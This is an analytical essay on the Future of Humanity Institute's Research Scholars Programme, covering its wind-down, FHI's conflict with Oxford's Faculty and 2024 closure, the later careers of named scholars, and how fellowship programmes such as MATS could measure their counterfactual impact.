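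FHI does not seem to have announced an end to the programme. It did not need to, because the contracts lasted two years and the programme would end when they ran out if nobody new was hired. Scholars who started in spring 2021 and stayed for the full term would have finished in spring 2023. This is the best estimate of when the last scholars left, though a part-time contract, a late start or an extension could have kept someone longer. According to Ough, the institute's staff had shrunk by June 2022 to its 2017 level, from before the programme existed.

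What happened to the 2021 grant is unknown. It may have paid the salaries of the third intake and supported doctoral students, and Open Philanthropy may have held back or recovered the rest. Sandberg's remark about unspent money concerns the 2018 award, not this one. It would have been hard to spend that much on junior researchers in two years without hiring many of them.

### The quarrel with the Faculty

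FHI's staff mostly blamed the Faculty's bureaucracy. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation" by rigid rules and slow decisions. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the freezes and other restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Several said relations had worsened after a new chair of the Faculty arrived in 2018. He declined to comment.

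In 2019, FHI staff had held a brainstorming session about what might destroy the institute, Ough reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his 2025 book. Many suggested some form of administrative trouble, and some named a hiring freeze. The programme, which was about to take its second intake, had more to lose from a freeze than a team of established researchers did, because it needed new contracts every year or two.

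FHI also gave the university reasons to be annoyed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to help run the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty with the bills. These offences were trivial, but Faculty staff had to deal with them while processing an unusually large number of grants and appointments.

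Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with its Faculty. He says it made several serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university, and failed to replace its informal structure gracefully as it grew. These admissions are more convincing than the complaints because they reflect badly on FHI.

Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the programme, had made a similar criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meaning, but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, which was already in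 place, but it may have made the freeze less likely to be lifted.

FHI's other attempts to gain independence from the Faculty went badly. It asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff told Ough that the request was poorly received. Senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university altogether. The AI governance team did leave in 2021, becoming the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, but the remaining staff valued their connection with Oxford. For a training programme, that connection included the university's name on a junior researcher's CV and its help with visas, both of which would have taken time to replace.

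### The closure

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

The university has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that closing the institute was a "difficult decision". When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The statement also acknowledged FHI's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom says officials told him that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has neither confirmed nor contradicted this.

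Some people suspected that FHI's closure had to do with an email from 1996 in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. He published the email, with an apology, in January 2023. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had influenced the closure and the university said no. Even if the email did influence the closure, it cannot explain why the programme stopped recruiting, because that happened more than two years before he published it.

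The claim about capacity is plausible for an institute that had outgrown the Faculty around it, but a shortage of administrators does not explain the freeze on fundraising, since some of the money could have paid for administrators. The Faculty was not hostile to every institute of this kind. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on big questions and had ties to effective altruism, stayed open there after FHI closed. Ough describes it as less eccentric and "more academically legible". He adds in his book that Oxford announced a new laboratory in the same Faculty within four months of the closure, with entirely different staff, for "big-picture thinking" about AI.

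## Where the scholars went

The only known FHI list of where its scholars went covers the ten who left in autumn 2020, and it records only what they were about to do. Evidence for later years comes from employers' staff pages, short biographies and the interviews in Ough's book.

A list like FHI's gives scholars' first jobs after the programme. FHI wanted scholars to become better at choosing valuable work, so it matters more whether they are still working on the long-term future some years later and whether they have influenced what others in the field think or do.

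A good first job does not guarantee a lasting career in the field or influence on it. A scholar might take a one-year research contract in AI governance and find nothing to follow it, or discover that she dislikes the work. Another might stay for decades and write reports that nobody acts on. A first outcome can also look worse than it is. Someone who starts a master's degree in economics may seem to have left the field, then return with skills it lacks, and a scholar who leaves in disagreement may influence the field by criticising it.

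### The first ten to leave

The Future of Humanity Institute announced the plans of eight of the ten.

| Scholar | Plan in autumn 2020 | Later position | Date of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, while finishing a DPhil | Head of Biosecurity Policy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | May 2024 |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team | Not established | |
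| Max Daniel | Project manager for the programme | Senior Program Officer, Coefficient Giving | April 2026 |
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at a think tank, with a part-time master's in security studies | Not established | |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI | Researcher, Inria | February 2026 |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of a DPhil place at Oxford in autonomous machines | Not established | |
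| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics, London School of Economics | Not established | |
| Ozzie Gooen | Running a research organisation on a $200,000 grant | Not established | |
| Two others | Not public | Not established | |

The people whose later positions are not established may well still work in the field.

Eight of the ten scholars made their plans public. Three had roles at FHI, two had research posts elsewhere, two were going to study full-time and one was running an organisation. So at least six of the ten, and possibly eight, had work lined up in or near FHI's subjects. The two who kept their plans private may have been waiting to sign a contract or tell an employer, or they may have had no plan.

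The announcement lists Acharya's employer as the "Centre for the Study of Emerging Technology". This is almost certainly a mistake for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, part of Georgetown University, where Acharya was also going to study.

Nelson and Acharya were combining jobs with degrees, so four of the eight expected to be students. That fits Cotton-Barratt's view that the programme could be a reasonable step before a doctorate. Bajgar, who went back to studying, had funding from a British research council and the AI company DeepMind, and FHI had made him an affiliate.

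The three jobs at FHI show that the institute thought well of its own scholars, but are weak evidence that anyone else would have hired them. The jobs also turned out to be insecure, because the hiring freeze began within months and the institute closed in April 2024. Anyone who had stayed until then had to find another employer, as Nelson and Daniel both did.

Later positions are known for only three of the ten, and those three were still in the field. The share of the ten who stayed could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent.

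### Max Daniel and grant-making

Daniel moved from managing the programme to working for its main funder, Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Max Daniel*, he joined in November 2022 and has also worked at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research.

He has had at least three titles there. Open Philanthropy's *Max Daniel*, an earlier version of the same biography, lists him as a Senior Program Associate on the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. Forethought's *Max Daniel*, which is undated, lists him as Open Philanthropy's Chief of Staff and Forethought's chair. By April 2026 he was a Senior Program Officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects", where "short timelines" refers to the expectation that very advanced AI will arrive soon.

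FHI had named grant-making as a possible career for its scholars. A grant-maker can influence more projects than most researchers, because he helps decide which ones get money. Daniel's biographies show that he stayed in the field, but they list his titles and not the grants he worked on or what came of them, so they don't show how much he influenced it.

Daniel's career also shows how closely the programme and its job market were connected. Open Philanthropy funded the programme and then hired him after he had been both a scholar and a manager on it. It was well placed to judge him, but being hired by a funder that already believed in the programme is weaker evidence of the programme's value than being hired by an employer with no stake in it. Daniel had also worked in effective altruism for two years before he became a scholar.

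### Cassidy Nelson and biosecurity

Nelson had already studied medicine in Queensland and public health in Melbourne, and had worked as a doctor on communicable diseases in Australia, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. She had also consulted for part of the World Health Organization in Geneva and for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in Washington.

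Cassidy Nelson's doctoral research was about detecting new pathogens. During the pandemic she worked on a study of three kinds of diagnostic tool in the British community, as she explains in her University of Oxford staff profile, *Showing articles associated with Cassidy Nelson*. She was most interested in nanopore sequencing, which reads genetic material directly. Unlike an ordinary test, which looks for one known virus, sequencing can detect a virus that nobody has thought to look for.

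In 2021 Nelson and ten co-authors wrote *Future Proof*, a report on how well Britain could withstand extreme risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London organisation that advises on such risks, published the report, and CLTR's two founders were among the co-authors. According to Sandberg's history of the Future of Humanity Institute, the *FHI Final Report*, the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech.

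The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) later put Nelson in charge of its biosecurity policy while she was still working on her doctorate. The announcement is undated, but she had the job by May 2024, when she appeared on CLTR's *Our Team* page.

Nelson had a good first job and was still in biosecurity more than three years later. Her influence is harder to judge. A minister's praise for a report with eleven authors is some evidence that officials noticed it, but it doesn't show that they did anything differently or that Nelson's contribution was the one that mattered. Her appointment gave her a better chance of changing policy, and CLTR's stated aim was for her to bring biological threats to the forefront of British policy.

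CLTR says Nelson co-led FHI's biosecurity team but does not mention the programme. In her own comments for the announcement, she discusses pandemic preparedness and her new colleagues, but not what the programme did for her.

### Carina Prunkl and the ethics of AI

Prunkl has two degrees in physics, a master's in the philosophy of physics and a doctorate in philosophy. While she was at FHI, she gave a talk on AI governance and ethics with Allan Dafoe, who ran the institute's governance team. The University of Oxford's collection of her recorded talks, *Carina Prunkl*, also includes a December 2020 discussion of whether AI threatens human autonomy. She had been due to start at the Institute for Ethics in AI two months earlier.

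Prunkl seems to have kept working on questions she studied as a scholar. In the summer of 2020, one scholar, whom Hadshar did not name but who was probably Prunkl, was studying how AI might affect autonomy. Autonomy and human oversight are still among Prunkl's main research subjects.

Carina Prunkl was later an assistant professor in the Netherlands, where she worked on fairness in algorithms and AI governance, according to Utrecht University's page *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. The university also lists organisations she has worked with on using AI responsibly, including the UK Ministry of Defence and the British embassy in Mexico. FHI says that unnamed scholars advised the Mexican government on its AI strategy. Prunkl's work with the embassy might mean she was one of them, but Utrecht gives no dates or details that would confirm it.

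By February 2026 Prunkl was at Inria, the French national institute for research in computer science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists her and Stephen Clare as its two lead writers. The report reviews research on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to manage them, and its intended readers include governments.

This is the clearest case of influence among the first ten leavers, because the lead writers of a review help decide which findings officials see and how much confidence to place in them. But the review summarises other people's research, and its contributors would have checked and argued over much of it. Rose Hadshar is also in the writing group, but she managed the programme as a member of staff and is not counted as a scholar here.

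Prunkl's staff page at Utrecht mentions her fellowship at the Institute for Ethics in AI but not her time at FHI. Anyone searching staff pages for former scholars would miss her there, though she has had one of the most successful careers of the group.

### Ozzie Gooen and a new organisation

Gooen was the only one of the eight who left to run an organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave him $200,000 for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

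This was a small sum for an institute but a large one by the fund's standards for this kind of work. At the exchange rate of autumn 2020 it came to about £154,000, enough to pay for one scholar for a little under two years if a scholar cost around £81,000 a year. FHI itself had received nearly $250,000 from the same fund by July 2022, according to *Future of Humanity Institute*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

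Gooen's interests predated the programme. The same topic page lists a post he wrote in 2013, five years before the first scholars arrived, about how effective altruists decide what to believe. It also lists a conversation about forecasting that he joined in July 2019. The new organisation's name suggests that it continues that work.

A grant is a good first outcome for a founder, because it shows that someone outside FHI was willing to fund the idea. But founders' prospects are probably less certain than those of people who take jobs in established organisations. An analyst who joins a think tank can do useful work even if her own project fails, while a founder also has to find the next grant, recruit people and persuade others to use the results. Gooen's later success depends on what the organisation produced after the first $200,000 and who relied on it, which cannot be learned from his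 2020 plan.

His organisation is the only one connected with the programme that is confirmed to have been founded by a scholar. The Centre for the Governance of AI also came out of FHI, but the institute's governance team set it up. FHI says that scholars gave in-depth advice on founding one new institute, but does not name it.

### Carla Cremer, who went back to study

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, became a critic of FHI. Her paper with Jess Whittlestone on early warning signs of advances in AI won a best-paper award in 2020. She also held positions at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. She then began a DPhil at Oxford in a laboratory that studies how people process information.

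Cremer moved away from the field, though her doctorate on human judgement could lead her back to it. She told Ough that FHI's research may have had an impact, but she thought much of it was poor and some of it possibly damaging to efforts to understand and deal with global risk.

Cremer thinks it is a mistake to divide existential risk into separate categories such as AI, engineered diseases and climate change. She would look instead at the institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of risk. Ough gives the example of diseases that pass from animals to people. Someone who treats pandemics as a separate problem may work on better masks, while someone following Cremer's approach would ask why factory farms make outbreaks more frequent. The farms' owners get the profits and everyone shares the danger, so the owners have little reason to stop.

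According to Ough, FHI usually replies to this kind of criticism that looking for deeper causes is reasonable but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small institution. That is a fair point about how forty people should spend their time, since they have a better chance of improving masks than of reforming world agriculture. It does not answer Cremer's complaint about quality, but readers cannot check that complaint because she names no particular piece of research in her quoted remarks.

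Cremer also blamed Bostrom's leadership. She said his stubbornness might be desirable in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that had to navigate politics. Her criticisms don't show whether the programme was useful to her. FHI said it wanted scholars who disagreed openly, and if Cremer is right about how to study risk, a scholar who left with her view learned something more valuable than one who adopted FHI's.

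Few people work on these questions, and their careers overlap. Cremer's co-author, Whittlestone, also wrote a paper with Prunkl. By May 2024, Whittlestone was head of AI policy at CLTR, where Nelson worked.

### Other confirmed scholars

Six more people can be identified as research scholars with reasonable confidence. One is Fin Moorhouse, according to Longview's *Fin Moorhouse*. Another is Luca Righetti, who appears with him in *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, a contributors' page from CJLPA, a journal of law, politics and art. A third is Michael Aird, whose application statement is public.

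The other three names come from FHI's list of writing by research scholars. Lukas Finnveden and Jennifer Lin each have pieces there with no co-author, so they must have been scholars. Toby Newberry wrote a listed paper with Toby Ord, who was not on the programme, so Newberry must have been the scholar.

Moorhouse had a degree in philosophy from Cambridge. His work has included the governance of outer space, discussions with the United Nations and a great deal of assistance to Ord at FHI. He then did research at Longview, which advises philanthropists. By 2025 he and Ord were both at Forethought. He told Ough that he would look back on his time at FHI "with fondness" and called it "a crazy and interesting thing to be part of", but he did not credit it with his later jobs.

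Righetti studied economics at Cambridge and was about to advise the British government's Office for AI when his biography was written. He also co-hosted a podcast, *Hear This Idea*, with Moorhouse. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that several junior researchers went on secondment to advise on technology policy, and his government post may have been one of these secondments. What he did afterwards is not established.

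Finnveden also still works in the field, as an outside collaborator of Forethought. The later positions of Aird, Lin and Newberry are not established.

Jan Kulveit, who led the COVID-19 forecasting work, was very probably a scholar too. Ough says that he worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023 but does not call him a scholar. Scholars had two-year contracts, so if he was one, he must have had an extension or moved to another post there. Other well-known FHI alumni are easy to mistake for scholars. Lewis Hammond, for instance, joined in 2019, but FHI was also employing research fellows and supporting doctoral students then, and Ough calls him only an AI researcher.

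### How much of the record is missing

The eight named leavers, Cremer and these six make fifteen confirmed scholars. At least twenty people took part, because Hadshar counted nineteen before Aird applied. If all eight places planned for 2021 were filled, the total was about 27. So between five and twelve scholars are unnamed, not counting Kulveit.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| People who joined the programme | 20 to about 27 |
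| Confirmed by name | 15 |
| Later position established | 6 |
| Of those, still in the field | 5 |

The five are Nelson, Prunkl, Daniel, Moorhouse and Finnveden. They make up a third of the named scholars and between 19 and 25 per cent of everyone who joined. These are minimum figures for how many stayed in the field. Scholars who stayed are much easier to find, so the table does not show that five in every six stayed.

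Suppose ten out of twenty scholars stayed in the field and ten left. Think tanks and funders publish staff biographies that often mention FHI, so a search might find eight of the ten who stayed. A bank or a school has less reason to mention FHI, so the search might find only two of the ten who left. Eight of the ten people found would then be in the field, although only half of the twenty scholars stayed.

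The scholars named here are also a selective sample. Several are known only because FHI included their writing in a list of work it was proud of, and others because they spoke to an author writing about the institute. A scholar who published nothing and took an ordinary job would appear in neither source.

Some successes are also reported without names. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says one scholar became Global Technical Advisor to the Center for Global Health Security and Diplomacy and another joined the British Standards Institute. It names neither, so either could already be on the list or among the missing. Ough says two research scholars helped Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, build a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still use. This may be the most influential work any scholar has done, but Ough does not name the two either, and he may be using "research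 scholar" more loosely than FHI did.

FHI's own summaries don't fill these gaps. FHI writes in its history that the junior researchers it lost after the freeze "have gone on to great things", but gives no names or numbers. The Future of Humanity Institute closing statement says that alumni will continue the research at Oxford and elsewhere. Ough writes of "dozens" of alumni in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but he includes everyone who worked at FHI over nineteen years, so his figure could be right even if few of those dozens were scholars on the programme.

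Much of the original record has also disappeared. By April 2024 an editor of the EA Forum's topic page thought little was left on FHI's old website. The surviving copy of the recruitment page lists no names under its heading for current scholars. Even pages that look recent can be years out of date. The CJLPA profile is dated April 2025 but describes Moorhouse and Righetti as working at FHI, which had closed a year earlier.

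Oxford employed all the scholars, so its personnel office must once have had their names and contract dates. Those records would show how many scholars there were, but someone would still have to ask each of them what they did next.

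## Whether the programme changed careers

The programme's counterfactual effect on the scholars' careers is the difference between what they did next and what they would have done without it. Even a complete list of what they did next would not show this difference.

The programme's effect on a scholar's career can't be judged from her later job alone. Suppose she becomes a biosecurity adviser in 2023. If she would otherwise have finished a doctorate and found the same kind of job in 2025, the programme got her there two years sooner. If she would have stayed in hospital medicine, it changed her whole career. If she would have been an adviser by 2022, it delayed her by a year.

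The programme's effect on biosecurity depends on whether the scholar would have reached similar work anyway, and on whether her employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If an equally good candidate was available, her appointment adds little by itself, although that candidate may then do something useful elsewhere.

The second answer probably varies a lot between jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's job market, counts only a few dozen grant-makers working on AI safety worldwide and says these posts are hard to fill. Max Daniel's move into grant-making therefore more likely filled a gap than a junior research appointment would have, though the review may describe a tighter market than the one he entered in 2022.

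### Why a good alumni list is weak evidence

FHI accepted 19 of 400 applicants, about 5 per cent, in its first two rounds. If 40 of the 400 were going to work on the long-term future whatever FHI decided, a committee looking for curiosity, initiative and attention to long-term effects would pick heavily from those 40. If 15 of the 19 scholars came from that group, at least 15 would later work in the field even if the programme had no effect on anyone.

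Among the known scholars, Daniel, Nelson and Gooen were all involved in related work before they joined, and might well have found more of it without FHI. The programme is more likely to have changed the direction of Prunkl, who came from physics and philosophy, but many philosophers moved into AI ethics in those years without a post at FHI.

The list is no better as evidence about replacement, because it names only the person who got each job, not the others on the shortlist.

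### What scholars and organisers thought

The most favourable statement in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* comes from a scholar who called joining "the best career decision I could have made at the time". The scholar said the programme's institutional, financial and community support had let them explore a new field and get established in it. This is more informative than general praise because it describes a specific change and how the programme helped bring it about. But the scholar could only guess what would have happened had they not joined, and could not yet know how their new career would go.

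Other scholars valued the people they met. One listed new project ideas and new contacts among the most valuable things they were getting from the programme, and another said it had put them in touch with "a dozen of my favorite people". Contacts like these can lead to jobs years later. But one scholar thought the programme had done much more for their personal growth than for their career or altruistic impact.

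Scholars' reasons for applying are also some evidence of how far the programme could have changed their plans. One had led the research wing of an effective altruism organisation and wanted to do research, but did not know in which area. Another arrived with a fairly specific idea of what to work on and expected to learn the necessary material from books and online resources. The programme could have affected the speed or quality of that scholar's work, but probably not its subject. A third wanted to work out a career plan and find out what kinds of research they were good at, so the programme could have influenced their plans much more.

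In August 2020 Hadshar agreed with a commenter that much of the programme's value would appear only after scholars left, and added that it was "still quite uncertain how large this value will be". Her best information was what the first scholars to leave had arranged to do next. The commenter had predicted that the alumni network would become very valuable over the next decade as the programme grew. The programme stopped growing within a year, so that benefit is likely to be smaller than the commenter expected.

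### The comparison FHI made

FHI tried to estimate what difference the programme made. In September 2020, Cotton-Barratt said its managers were recording where scholars went next and expected to check on them again a few years later. The managers asked scholars how useful the programme had been and what they guessed they would have done without it. They also considered whether work done on the programme was directly useful, and formed their own impressions of whether they had helped.

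Most importantly, they compared scholars with some people who had narrowly not joined "for one reason or another". That phrase could cover both applicants who just missed a place and the few who declined an offer, and the two groups are not equally good for comparison. FHI had judged the people who declined to be good enough, but they presumably had better options, which would partly explain their later success.

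Cotton-Barratt said FHI had no plans to publish any of this, because so few people had been through the programme that protecting their privacy would be hard. He liked the idea of publishing aggregate summaries once there was more data, but had not thought seriously about whether they could be both anonymous and useful. Neither FHI nor its main funder seems to have published one since.

In the same thread, Cotton-Barratt described what success and failure might look like after ten years. If the programme succeeded, scholars would have used their time to think seriously about what was possible, and then led many major new projects. The public record falls well short of that, since Gooen's institute is the only organisation that a scholar is confirmed to have founded, but FHI's list of alumni is too incomplete to rule out that outcome.

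In the bad case, scholars might have done more without the programme. He pointed to the loss of academic pressure and suggested that FHI might also be fostering a community that was too inward-looking. A list of scholars' later jobs could not distinguish this case from a modest success. Someone who becomes a respected researcher after two years at FHI looks successful even if she would have been a better researcher after two years in a strong university department.

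He also said the programme was aimed mostly at effects about 40 years away, with effects at around 15 years an important secondary target. Counting from 2020, that means about 2060 and 2035. Any study of careers done now can therefore measure only a step that FHI hoped would lead to those effects.

### How later programmes measure themselves

FHI was not unusual in publishing so little. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 training and fellowship programmes in the field and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The specialist used AI to find and extract the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the original page. FHI's programme had closed years before and was not among the 17.

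| What programmes had published | Number out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| Full cost per successful outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the main figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned what participants would have done otherwise relied on asking the participants themselves. These programmes all scored their applicants, rejected most of them and kept their contact details, so each could have compared the people it accepted with those it turned away. FHI began such a comparison in 2020, but outsiders learned no more from it than from the other programmes.

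MATS, a fellowship in which experienced researchers mentor people entering AI safety, was one of the more open programmes. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Those who had left the field may have been less inclined to respond. MATS reported that 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. The auditor objected that this figure combines two very different answers. Someone who says "possibly" may think the fellowship made little difference.

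The auditor was most struck that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen are among the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be counting the results of good selection as results of its training. The same concern applies less directly to FHI's scholars, because it is harder to give up a salary for two years than a stipend for a few months, and FHI does not seem to have asked them whether they would have joined unpaid.

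Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it did not aim only for placements that would never have happened otherwise. He cited two founders, Marius Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland. Hobbhahn had said that his organisation, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS. Hoogland thought his research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

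Kidd is right that speed is valuable, especially if very advanced AI is only a few years away. But the claim that a programme got someone into the field a year early is also counterfactual and needs the same evidence. The auditor pointed out that it is easy to observe how long participants take to reach their first job and compare that with rejected applicants. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months and another 14 per cent said one to six months, but nobody knows how quickly similar people published without it.

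Speed is a less obvious benefit of FHI's programme, which may have delayed scholars who could already have found a research job.

Kidd also argued that the best applicants would presumably have gone elsewhere if they had a better offer. The same could be said of FHI's scholars, since few people turned FHI down. This shows that the scholars expected the programme to be their best option, but their second-best option may have been almost as good.

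A 2025 survey of MATS alumni suggests how such programmes help. Asked what MATS had done for them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. According to the analysis, the 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and their answers were subjective.

An Oxford post may have helped FHI's scholars both by building skills that made them better at their jobs and by giving them a CV line or a reference, but no published evidence separates the two effects. A CV line or a reference mainly helps its holder get a job ahead of someone else, so it can transform one career while adding little to the field. It has some value to employers, because a programme that has already screened hundreds of applicants saves them some of that work.

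### Comparing admitted applicants with near-misses

A near-miss comparison follows people who were narrowly admitted and people who were narrowly rejected. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* uses "near misses" to mean applicants who would have been a good fit but for whom there was no room. If a committee could barely choose between the two groups, they probably had similar prospects, so a later difference between them is some evidence of the programme's effect.

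If FHI had admitted ten people in one round and tracked the next ten on its list, it might have found eight of the admitted group and five of the others working in the field five years later. That gap of 30 percentage points would be large if the programme had caused it.

If the programme made no difference, the same 13 of the 20 people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. There are 77,520 ways to choose 13 people from 20, and in 27,120 of them one group of ten has at least three more successes than the other. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance is therefore 27,120 ÷ 77,520, or about 0.35. This is the p-value from a two-sided Fisher exact test, a standard method for small groups. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat chance as an unlikely explanation.

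So one cohort could not show whether the programme changed careers. With five successes among the near-misses, even nine out of ten in the admitted group would give a p-value of 0.14, and only ten out of ten would bring it below 0.05. A p-value of 0.35 would not show that the programme had failed either, because the data would fit anything from a slightly harmful programme to one that raised the success rate by 60 percentage points.

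Selection is a difficulty as well as chance, because the ten people admitted would probably be somewhat better than the next ten. If FHI's ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with later ability, as assumed earlier, the top ten of 250 applicants would start about 0.3 standard deviations ahead of the next ten. If success depended only on ability and half the near-misses succeeded, a little over 60 per cent of the admitted group would succeed without the programme's help. Selection could therefore account for more than a third of the 30-point gap.

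A regression discontinuity design can separate the programme's effect from differences in applicants' ability. Researchers plot every applicant's later success against their application score and look for a sudden jump at the admission cutoff. Success should rise gradually with score on both sides of the cutoff, and only the programme should cause a jump. The method needs many applicants close to the cutoff, but FHI admitted about ten people a round.

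The comparison also depends on how a programme separates accepted applicants from rejected ones. A staff member or collaborator of ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, said in reply to the audit that a programme may admit everyone above a fixed standard instead of filling a set number of places. Rejected applicants would then have fallen short of the standard, though the commenter still expected the fifteenth and sixteenth people on a list to be much alike.

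The same commenter objected, more seriously, that programmes may produce most of their value through two or three exceptional people who were never close to rejection, so comparing borderline applicants would miss them. The auditor answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed on their own. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so for founding an organisation or changing research direction, where good company and free time might matter a great deal even to very able people. Comparing borderline applicants would help a funder decide whether to pay for two more places, but not whether the whole programme was worth having.

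### Pooling cohorts and programmes

Combining cohorts reduces the role of chance. If the success rates stayed at 80 and 50 per cent, two cohorts of ten scholars, each compared with ten near-misses, would give a p-value of about 0.10, and three would give about 0.03. FHI's first two intakes came to 19 people, so its data would have fallen just short of statistical significance even if the programme had an effect this big. A study would need around 45 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting such an effect, or about 300 in each group if the true rates were 80 and 70 per cent.

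Medical training programmes have done this kind of study even with small annual intakes. *The Harold Amos Medical Faculty Development Program* combined six years of applicants to an American award for doctors starting academic careers. It found similar academic productivity among the 76 people who won funding and the 48 who were interviewed but did not win it. The result does not carry over to FHI, which had a different purpose and different applicants, but it shows the risk of judging a selective programme by its winners alone.

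*Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* studied an American fellowship that took 10 to 15 people a year. Because the intake was so small, the study had to go back to people who entered from 1987 onwards and left by the end of 2011, which gave it 205 alumni to contact. It compared them with applicants the programme had interviewed and turned down. It excluded fellows who stayed for less than a year, which could make a programme look better than it was if unhappy people leave early. A study of FHI should count everyone who started, including those who left early.

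FHI's second intake was harder to get into than the first and spent more of its contract in the pandemic, so researchers should compare each intake with the applicants who narrowly missed a place in it before combining the results. Pooling data across organisations would give a larger sample, but the result would be an average for fellowships in general. A two-year salaried post with free choice of projects could be much better or worse than that average.

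None of this would show whether someone equally good would have filled an alumnus's job. To find out, researchers would have to ask employers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the alumnus had not applied. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers at the time of the appointment, in a survey of little more than one question. It is too late to do that for FHI's scholars, but some of the people who hired them may still remember.

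### Whether FHI's records could still be used

A study of FHI's programme would need the names of people who narrowly did not join, and those records may no longer exist. Applications went through Oxford's recruitment system, and British employers commonly delete unsuccessful candidates' files after a year or so. FHI's own notes on these people might have survived longer, but FHI closed in April 2024 and nobody has said what happened to the notes.

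If the records survive, researchers would need a legal basis for using them, since applicants supplied their details to get a job, not to take part in a study. The auditor recommended that researchers either ask past applicants for consent or document why the research justifies using the records, then remove names before the analysis and report no individual results. Cotton-Barratt recognised that privacy would be harder to protect at FHI than at a larger programme. A table showing that one scholar from the first intake had left the field might let former colleagues identify that person.

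Researchers could then trace many people's careers without surveying them. *Evaluation of the academic achievements of clinician health services research scientists* used public records of publications and grants to compare doctors on a Mayo Clinic research programme with rejected applicants and holders of other awards. That would work less well for FHI, whose scholars also went into policy and grant-making. Researchers would have to search equally thoroughly for scholars and rejected applicants, because FHI publicised its scholars and had no reason to publicise the people it rejected.

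Without the records, someone could ask former members of the selection committee which rejected applicants they remembered, or invite people who were rejected after an interview to come forward. But the committee would be more likely to remember those who later became well known, and volunteers would mostly be people still in touch with the movement. Both biases would make the rejected applicants look more successful than they were, and the programme less useful.

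## Later fellowships compared with the programme

Most fellowships that now train people to work on existential risk last a few months and deal mainly with AI. Four of them are useful to compare with FHI's programme because they give participants different amounts of freedom and supervision.

MATS runs its mentored fellowship in AI safety mostly in Berkeley and London. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as FHI's governance team, runs fellowships on AI policy in London and Washington. ERA, originally the Existential Risk Alliance, holds its main fellowship in Cambridge. PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruits people from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology to apply what they know to AI safety.

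The table gives the latest terms each organisation has advertised. The MATS pay is for summer 2027. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* and ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the terms for early 2027. PIBBSS is running a fully funded fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, but the table shows the pay and cohort size of its first fellowship, in 2022.

| | FHI's programme | MATS | GovAI | ERA | PIBBSS |
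|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two years | 10 to 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 weeks | About three months |
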